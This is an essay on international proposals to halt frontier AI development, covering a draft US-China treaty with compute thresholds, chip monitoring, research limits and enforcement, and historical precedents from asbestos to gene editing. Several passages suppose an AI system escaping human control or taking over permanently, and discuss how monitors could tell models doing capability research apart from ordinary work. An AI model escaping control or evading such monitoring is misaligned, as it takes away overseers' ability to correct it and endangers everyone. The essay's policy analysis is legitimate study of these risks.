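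The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, to which they could later add other powerful states. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director-general could change some limits immediately, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. Other members could propose amendments but not vote on them. The rules could be updated quickly, but most of the world would have to accept limits set by two rivals.

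**Training.** The draft sets limits by the total computation in a training run:

| Type of training | Computation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved methods only, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| New model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

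The ban starts at less than a hundredth of the computation used in the largest training runs of 2025. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 other models that existed by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because better methods will get more out of each operation. They would rather limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They also limit further training because developers have already published many models' weights. Governments cannot recall those models, but they might be able to prevent large changes to them.

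**Chips.** Within 120 days, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

The number 16 fits the training limits. A cluster of that size, running efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone could therefore secretly train a small model but would struggle to complete a banned training run.

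**Research.** That calculation holds only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, 16 unmonitored chips could do in about 81 days what now takes them two years. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on spreading training across many small sites. It also restricts work on designing better AI chips and improving how they are manufactured. Members could not fund, publish or teach research in the prohibited category.

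Members of the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that had not joined. The main reward for joining is that a country could keep using AI chips under supervision. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence after leaving.

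**Ending the halt.** The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had demonstrated success for years and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The agreement's articles include none of these conditions, so governments would have to decide later what counts as success.

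### What would stay legal

People could keep using existing chatbots, and factories could keep making AI chips. Researchers could train small models without permission and work on AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling. The director-general could approve larger training runs for self-driving cars or medical technology, but the United States or China could veto them.

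Allowing people to run existing models was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. Scher and colleagues allowed it partly because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By late 2026, existing models were doing a substantial share of the work at leading AI companies. Monitors would now have to distinguish a model writing ordinary software from one looking for better training methods, which is much harder than spotting a large training run. Scher and colleagues warned that delay could have this effect. Governments adopting the draft today would probably need to restrict what some existing models do, or shut them down.

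### Negotiating first or pausing first

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, so they outline a series of steps. The American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. The two countries would then exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. They would test inspection methods before accepting binding limits, and the halt would begin only when the full agreement took effect.

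Halting AI development by international agreement would resemble how countries have built up arms control, but it may be too slow. The START I treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If an AI agreement took that long, companies could advance the technology far enough to make the agreement pointless before anyone signed it.

Lifland would have the United States first stop AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. He considers the draft by Scher and colleagues one acceptable result. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, while trying to slow China down.

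His plan would test Amodei's prediction that nobody could persuade China to accept a deal, by making a serious offer backed by a pause. The pause would use up some of the American lead, which the AI Futures Project puts at about a year at most. China might also stall to catch up, so American negotiators would need to decide in advance what progress would justify continuing the pause. Even so, if talks failed after three months, the United States could resume development with most of its lead.

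### Objections to the design

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think the limits on computation would not hold without it. Improvements can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step, equal to about two years of normal progress. They hope to keep the ban narrow and note that the leading AI companies employed only about 5,000 technical staff in 2025.

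The need for some limit on research is hard to dispute if a halt is to last decades, but the promise that the limit would be narrow is less convincing. The draft defines AI so broadly that Scher and colleagues concede the definition may need refining to exclude spellcheckers. Better chips serve scientists and engineers as well as AI developers. American law offers an uncomfortable precedent. Since 1946 the government has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

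Another worry is that the provisions on military force could start the kind of conflict the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force in this way, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They expect an open threat of force to deter cheating and written rules to limit abuse. An attacker would have to publish its reasons, keep its response proportionate and stop once the danger had passed.

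But the council would review an attack only after it had begun, and because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could probably veto a finding against itself. A threat of force is also much more believable against a small country than against either of those two. If China built a secret data centre, an American strike would risk war between nuclear powers. The agreement would therefore depend mainly on both countries continuing to want it.

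Critics also ask why the halt should have no end date. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't know whether it would be enough, so they think governments should prepare for a long one. Some AI companies hope to finish alignment research sooner by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to help might be untrustworthy or too weak to solve the problem.

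The proposal is right that nobody can set a deadline for a scientific discovery, but its voting rule creates a separate problem. Either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other had concluded that it was safe to proceed. The agreement could instead expire every few years unless both countries renewed it, but each would then have a date by which to prepare for a race.

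## Technologies adopted before their risks were understood

Governments that halted AI development now would be acting before the disaster they feared had happened. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, explained why acting this early is difficult. While a technology is new, governments could change its course easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, people rely on the technology and "control has become costly and slow". Amodei cited this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, when he explained why he had at first asked governments mainly for transparency.

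Further study of a new technology can reveal only some of its risks early on. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that early designs are still changing, and that many effects appear only after people have built the technology into their economy and daily lives. Collingridge had an answer to his own dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma rarely engage with the rest of his work.

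### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct. A choice is easy to correct if people would notice a mistake soon and could fix it quickly and cheaply. He called the price of the fix the "control cost" and, where nobody knew it in advance, recommended options with low fixed costs, which waste less money if they fail. He also wanted societies to keep several technologies in use, because a country with many small power stations can change course more easily than one with a few large ones.

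Suppose technology A brings benefits of 100 but would cost 500 to undo, while technology B brings benefits of 90 and would cost 20 to undo. If *p* is the chance that the technology turns out to be harmful, A is worth 100 − 500*p* and B is worth 90 − 20*p*. A is the better choice only if *p* is below about 2%. Early on, nobody knows whether *p* is 1% or 20%, so Collingridge would choose B and accept its slightly smaller benefits.

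He also described what makes a technology harder to correct. Competing firms or countries may all try to improve the same technology instead of looking for alternatives, and experts whose work depends on it tend to be too optimistic about it. Large-scale technologies, marked by long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, are also harder to correct. His examples included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. Genus and Stirling fault him for never explaining how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over it.

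### Four case histories

Leaded petrol, asbestos, thalidomide and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) were all widely used before anyone controlled their main harms.

| Technology | First use | Credible warning | Main harm | Effective control | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1924–25 | Damage to children's brains | 1970s to 1990s in the US, 2021 worldwide | Industry paid for the research |
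| Asbestos | 1879 (start of Canadian mining) | 1898 | Lung disease and cancer | 1999 in Britain, 2005 across the EU | Slow diseases and weak enforcement |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | Damage to the ozone layer | 1987 treaty, 1996 ban in industrialised countries | Nobody suspected harm for 40 years |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 (birth defects) | Deaths and malformations in babies | 1961–62 | Nobody had tested it properly in pregnancy |

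In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale two years later. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. The US Surgeon General called a one-day conference the following May, where many experts warned of likely harm to public health. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), an alcohol additive was just as effective, and experts judged it cleaner. American companies chose lead anyway, and the rest of the world followed.

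A government committee found no grounds for banning leaded petrol but recommended further study. The industry funded nearly all of that research for decades. The leading authority was Robert Kehoe, a medical adviser to the lead additive's manufacturer, whose work supported a "safe" threshold that later proved wrong. Collingridge calls the dominance of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem". In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. By then, leaded petrol was releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe.

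Warnings about asbestos came even earlier. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man who said that ten people had been working in his room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Gee and Greenberg add in *Asbestos* that by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

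In 1930 a British government study found that 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the asbestos industry had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Parliament introduced rules on dust in 1931, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions in the next 37 years, and the rules did not cover builders and others who used asbestos outside the factories. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. He published this even though the company's directors tried to suppress it. Five years later, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that could develop after only months of exposure. Britain did not ban all forms of asbestos until 1999. At about that time, researchers expected past exposure to cause between 250,000 and 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years.

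Gee and Greenberg attribute much of the delay to the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. By the time doctors had measured the harm from old dust levels, factories were usually cleaner, so their owners could argue that the evidence no longer applied. Disproving this took another 20 to 40 years, and then the owners could make the same argument again. Murray told the 1906 inquiry that conditions had improved, and a study presented in 1964 suggested that the danger at one factory might have disappeared. Workers also took comfort from seeing healthy pensioners at the company's annual party, where they could not see the colleagues who had died.

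Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer behind leaded petrol, led the team that developed CFCs in 1928. They replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, and for more than 40 years they seemed safer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there, destroying ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States announced a ban on CFCs in most spray cans in 1977, and it took effect the next year. Most of Europe took several years longer to follow.

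In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFC production. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, by the American environmental institute IGSD, describes the world's response to the 1974 warning about CFCs as immediate, whereas Mégie (2006) stresses that international rules came only in the mid-1980s. The thirteen years between the warning and the treaty were a long wait, though much shorter than the wait of about a hundred years for an asbestos ban.

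The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as an unusually safe sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. Doctors reported nerve damage in some patients from 1959. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that he suspected the drug of causing severe birth defects, and the company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks. It stayed on sale in Canada until March 1962 and in Japan until that September. The drug caused malformations in about 10,000 babies worldwide, and many of them died.

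### Unknown risks and ignored warnings

Collingridge's dilemma fits CFCs well. In 1940 no government could reasonably have banned a refrigerant for destroying ozone, because nobody knew it could. The dilemma fits lead and asbestos less well. In both cases people had reported deaths while the industry was still small, and substitutes were available. Petrol companies could have used alcohol instead of lead, and many American oil refineries were already using mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s. Governments knew enough to investigate further or impose stricter controls, but chose not to.

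Before 1961 Grünenthal, the maker of thalidomide, had no proof that the drug harmed unborn babies, but it had not done the tests that might have revealed the danger. Some drug companies were already testing products on pregnant animals in the 1950s. This kind of ignorance is partly a choice, and governments can reduce it by requiring safety tests before a product is sold.

Hindsight makes some of the warnings look clearer than they were. Deane's report was about damaged lungs, and she could not have known that asbestos also caused mesothelioma. A government that acted on her report in 1900 would have had reason to reduce dust but little reason to ban asbestos. Gee and Greenberg argue that reducing dust would still have made the later cancers less common. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that a ban in 1965, soon after experts accepted that asbestos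 caused mesothelioma, would have prevented some 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of asbestos disease expected there by 2030.

Sound warnings are often ignored because the costs of acting on them come first. The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* explains that the costs of prevention are usually short-term and fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction are spread out and come later. Turner Brothers, a British asbestos company, made almost £9 million in profit in 1965, but most of the cost of the illness its asbestos caused fell on workers, their families and the health service. More research would not have changed those incentives, although independent research made the harm harder to deny.

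### What ended each use

Catalytic converters did much to end the use of leaded petrol. Most new American cars had them from 1975 to reduce other pollutants. A coating of lead stops them working, so petrol stations had to sell unleaded fuel whether or not drivers worried about lead causing brain damage. The US Environmental Protection Agency had already ordered gradual cuts in lead, and it made much deeper ones in the mid-1980s as evidence of harm to children accumulated. Children's blood lead levels fell quickly. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

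Asbestos use was already falling steeply when the bans came. Imports into the European Union fell from more than 800,000 tonnes in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993, as substitutes improved and regulation tightened. In the United States, where a court overturned most of a federal ban in 1991, lawsuits were especially important. Johns-Manville, then the world's largest asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it, although it was still profitable. But most of the people suing had breathed the dust decades earlier, so the lawsuits came too late to protect them.

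The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because its members could adjust it. It began by requiring only partial cuts in CFCs, and members tightened the limits as the evidence grew stronger. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont, the largest producer, had come round to supporting international limits in 1986 and had substitutes in development. According to The Open University, global CFC production fell by nearly 90% between 1988 and 2000. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman, who had helped discover the damage, attributed the prospect of an end to the problem to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

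The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because its regulator could keep a new drug off the market. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received the application for thalidomide in September 1960 and kept sending it back because the evidence was poor. She later asked about nerve damage as well. The American company that had applied handed out more than two million tablets for supposed trials, but only 17 affected babies are known in the United States, compared with thousands in West Germany.

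Kelsey only had to find that the company had not shown the drug to be safe, and she did so without predicting the birth defects. But the law allowed a drug onto the market automatically unless the FDA objected in time. In 1962 Congress required every new drug to have the agency's approval before it could be sold. Amodei wants a government agency to have this kind of power over frontier models.

### The European Environment Agency's studies

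The case for acting earlier owes much to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers 14 hazards, including asbestos and CFCs. The agency asked specialists when the first credible warning came, what governments did about it and what their response cost. It concluded that some harms could not have been foreseen but that governments had ignored many warnings. The report's twelve lessons include monitoring health and the environment for long periods, keeping regulators independent of interested parties, comparing alternatives, and acting on "reasonable grounds for concern" without waiting for proof.

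All 14 cases are what the agency calls false negatives, hazards that governments wrongly treated as harmless. Such cases can show the harm done by ignoring a correct warning, but not how often warnings are correct. If regulators received 1,000 warnings and 50 were correct, readers of a book about 14 of those 50 would learn nothing about the other 950.

The authors also had a stake in many of the cases they described. Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The agency disclosed this and asked them to be objective. The Collegium Ramazzini, an academy co-founded by the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff, was among those that advised the agency on which cases to include in the 2013 volume. Maynard reviewed the first volume in *Late lessons from early warnings* and thought some of its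 cases were clear and others less so.

The agency had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution for the first volume but found none of them suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from critics of regulation, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, cases where the critics had overlooked other hazards, or attempts to reduce one risk that created another.

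The four false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some died from its side effects, and the epidemic never came. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was clearer evidence of a pandemic. Others feared that distribution would then take too long, a reasonable worry because most of the vaccine had come too late in the 1957 pandemic. But stockpiling would have been easier to correct, and Collingridge would probably have favoured it.

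Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but finding only four false alarms among 88 cases is weaker evidence for that than it seems. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that their criteria classed many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a statistical association as proof of a cause. If half of the unsettled cases had led to regulation and eventually proved harmless, the count would rise from 4 to about 19. Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out scares that led to no regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim frightened parents into refusing the vaccine, and vaccination rates in Britain fell.

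The studies are much better evidence about why governments respond late than about how often they should respond. The warnings about CFCs in 1974 and swine flu in 1976 both came from competent scientists with a plausible theory, but only the CFC warning was right. Banning CFCs in spray cans was cheap and easy to reverse, while nobody could withdraw the swine flu vaccine from the 40 million people who had already received it.

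### How far the pattern carries over to AI

The companies that sold lead and asbestos mostly denied the danger, whereas some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the companies building it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction before anyone had built a system capable of causing it, so governments were warned early. A company's warning about its own product is more believable than its reassurance, since the warning might scare off customers and invite regulation. But the warning also partly serves the company's interest, because saying that a product could overpower humanity advertises how powerful it is.

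The companies have kept developing AI despite these warnings. Asbestos firms could keep selling only as long as enough people doubted the danger, whereas an AI company can admit the danger and argue that if it stopped, a less careful rival would take its place. Collingridge's point about competition therefore applies to AI more directly than the history of industrial denial does.

The evidence also differs. Deane and Murray could point to sick workers, but nobody has died in an AI takeover, so the largest fears depend on theory, experiments and smaller incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Molina and Rowland were in a similar position in 1974, when they had a calculation but no measured hole in the ozone layer. Their calculation, however, followed from chemistry that other scientists could test in a laboratory, whereas forecasts of AI takeover depend on how future systems will behave,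 which researchers cannot yet test directly.

At least one warning about AI already looks premature. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading text on a large scale. It released smaller versions first and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm and OpenAI could end it at any time, so even if it was a mistake, it was a minor one.

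Research on AI risks lags behind the technology, much as research on asbestos did. For example, METR's review of automated research by Anthropic's July models came out in November. Developers can always respond that their newest model has better safeguards, just as factory owners pointed to cleaner air. But asbestos exposure was usually falling while researchers caught up, whereas AI models become more capable, so an old finding of low risk may be too reassuring about newer models.

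In each of the four histories, people also survived to correct the mistake. Europe banned asbestos after many people had died, and the ozone layer is recovering. If an AI system took permanent control, nobody could regulate it afterwards. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that the strongest reason for early precaution against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience, rather than that they are uncertain. He also warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own. This argument for early precaution applies only to irreversible dangers. Governments can learn from fraud, lost jobs and most cyberattacks after they happen.

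Collingridge's remedy helps to rank some of the choices about AI development, though it does not settle whether to halt it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Frontier data centres show most of Collingridge's signs of inflexibility, since they are enormous, expensive and specialised, so each new one makes it more costly to change course later. An untrained model has no users to object if a government forbids it. But the open-ended halt that MIRI's researchers propose would also be hard to correct, so by Collingridge's standard a halt that governments had to renew would be safer to try.

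## Technologies that were delayed, restricted or abandoned

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, looked for useful technologies that people knew how to build but did not, and found a great many. A study limited to technologies that were restricted only after they reached the market, such as leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs, would miss these cases.

Some of the technologies in Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) came late. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases governments dropped a technology on purpose. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times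 as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early kind of internet. Maas has also compiled a longer list of about 160 candidates, though he says many of them need much more investigation.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed to stop them better than the weapons that states never built. People who do know about an unbuilt weapon often assume that the technology would never have worked, and that governments would otherwise have raced to develop it.

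That explanation is sometimes correct, as Maas accepts. For example, cost helped to end work on the nuclear-powered aircraft. Some of his other cases hardly involve restraint. American drivers in the early 1900s, for instance, came to prefer petrol cars to electric ones. He also includes the Tokugawa ban on guns, though historians consider accounts of it exaggerated. And his list cannot show how often people refuse useful technologies, because nobody knows how many they could have refused but didn't.

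AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which someone had good reason to pursue a technology but held back because of ethical objections or harms that would mostly fall on others. It estimates that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, yet opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even preliminary experiments. It also estimates that vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers could have saved between 100,000 and a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic. These figures suggest that restraint can be a mistake. They are very rough, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous margin for the claim that people always pursue valuable technologies to be true.

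### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in animals. Mertz described her plan at a summer course, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the experiment before it spread a cancer-causing gene through the human population. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg saw no real danger at first. Mertz gave up the project, and Berg called off the experiments early the next year.

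Within two years, other researchers had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

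The eleven signatories had no power over anyone else, but they included several of the people best placed to do the experiments. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the same work. One company that sold the enzymes for cutting DNA enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for it. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had "universally observed" the moratorium. No breach came to light, but nobody inspected laboratories to confirm that everyone complied.

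In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume research on recombinant DNA. Some resisted calling any experiment hazardous because they feared that the moratorium would become permanent. Berg recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead under four levels of containment. A few experiments would still have to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

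The 1974 letter set no end date, but asked scientists to wait until the hazards were better understood or until there were adequate ways to stop the recombinant DNA molecules from spreading. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. Peterson dates the return to experiments to mid-1976, almost two years after the letter. Scientists then tested the feared hazards and found them much smaller than expected, and NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978.

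Scientists gave up some time and some priority over their rivals, but little money, because the industry did not exist yet. But in November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique on behalf of two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech. The following winter, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they discovered the breach on 4 February 1977 but kept working with the results before eventually destroying them. Genentech legally avoided the guidelines by building an artificial gene, though private companies did not have to follow them anyway, since NIH could bind only its own staff and the people it funded.

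The moratorium therefore worked in the short period when a small group of academics controlled the field and few people could make money from it. Economic interests are already at stake in AI, and Berg himself doubted that the same approach would succeed where such interests or deeply held values were involved.

### Nuclear weapons programmes

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (another summary of Bleek's paper gives sixteen), and ten acquired usable weapons. About two thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never got it, but most of those that launched a programme did. The second figure is less encouraging for anyone who hopes AI can be stopped, but it is probably the better comparison, because the leading AI companies are well past the exploring stage.

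South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up, according to SIPRI (2020), a Swedish peace research institute. According to Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, the programme began in the early 1970s as research on explosives for mining and construction. It officially became a weapons programme in about 1977, as South Africa grew more isolated over apartheid and Cuban troops gathered in Angola. The government never planned to use the bombs in battle. If someone threatened its territory, it would first tell the United States and other powers in private that it had them, and then, if nobody came to help, reveal them publicly or set one off underground.

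By 1989 South Africa had six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. The Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. F. W. de Klerk became president that September and ordered officials to investigate dismantling the bombs. According to Stumpf, they were no longer needed and might become a liability. Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, would also help to end the country's isolation. Stumpf was an insider defending a policy he had carried out, and many observers suspect that de Klerk's government also didn't want to leave nuclear weapons to a future African National Congress government.

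Workers took the bombs apart between July 1990 and the middle of 1991, and an independent auditor appointed by de Klerk checked the process. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 but told the world about the bombs only in March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then had to reconstruct what had happened, which was harder because the government had destroyed its records. In August 1994 they confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the weapons, according to South African History Online. The decision has held for more than thirty years, although the country still has much of the highly enriched uranium.

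A single leader could stop the programme, and he gave up weapons he no longer thought he needed. Outside pressure and protection mattered more in Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on the United States for their defence and abandoned their programmes after the American government pressed them to. The treaty was weak at first. An article republished by Bunk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier", because France, China and several countries with active programmes stayed out.

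Some countries have had reason to regret giving up nuclear weapons or programmes. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya surrendered its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 Western air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader. A government considering whether to give up a powerful form of AI will know about both cases.

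### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within a year, nineteen European countries had signed an agreement against cloning people, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. Almost thirty years after Dolly, no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned person. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning or human genetic modification, even though there has not been much explicit coordination and she thinks these technologies would make them more competitive.

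Human cloning was easy to give up. Few people want a clone, many find the idea repellent, and most cloned animal embryos die. Editing the genes of embryos is more tempting because it might prevent inherited diseases. Any change would also pass to the child's descendants. But couples at risk can usually test several embryos and choose a healthy one, which gives them most of the benefit without editing.

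CRISPR, a cheap and precise gene-editing tool, appeared in 2012. *Trust in Science* likens scientists' response to that of Berg's generation, with informal discussions, a published appeal and then a conference. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington concluded that nobody should use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until it was safe and society broadly agreed to it. National laws and medical regulators would have to enforce this.

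He Jiankui, a biologist in Shenzhen, ignored the summit's conclusion. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Chinese guidelines forbade the procedure but set no serious penalties. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. In 2019 a group of scientists that included Paul Berg called for a worldwide moratorium. In 2020 a survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it.

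The ban has mostly held, and the breach made it stronger. But detection depended largely on luck and on He Jiankui's wish for fame. A journalist found an entry for his trial in a public register, and He then described the experiment himself. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans and had not stopped him. A more secretive scientist could probably have hidden the experiment for longer. Commercial interest is also growing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

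How much a ban achieves also depends on how much damage one breach can do. He Jiankui's experiment seriously wronged three children, but everyone else continued to hold back. A ban on dangerous AI might have to be much tighter, because one developer that broke it could publish a model for anyone to copy or, if the worst fears are right, lose control of it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. He gave up relatively little, since military planners doubted that such weapons were reliable and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they may work with dangerous microbes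 for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines.

The treaty created no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

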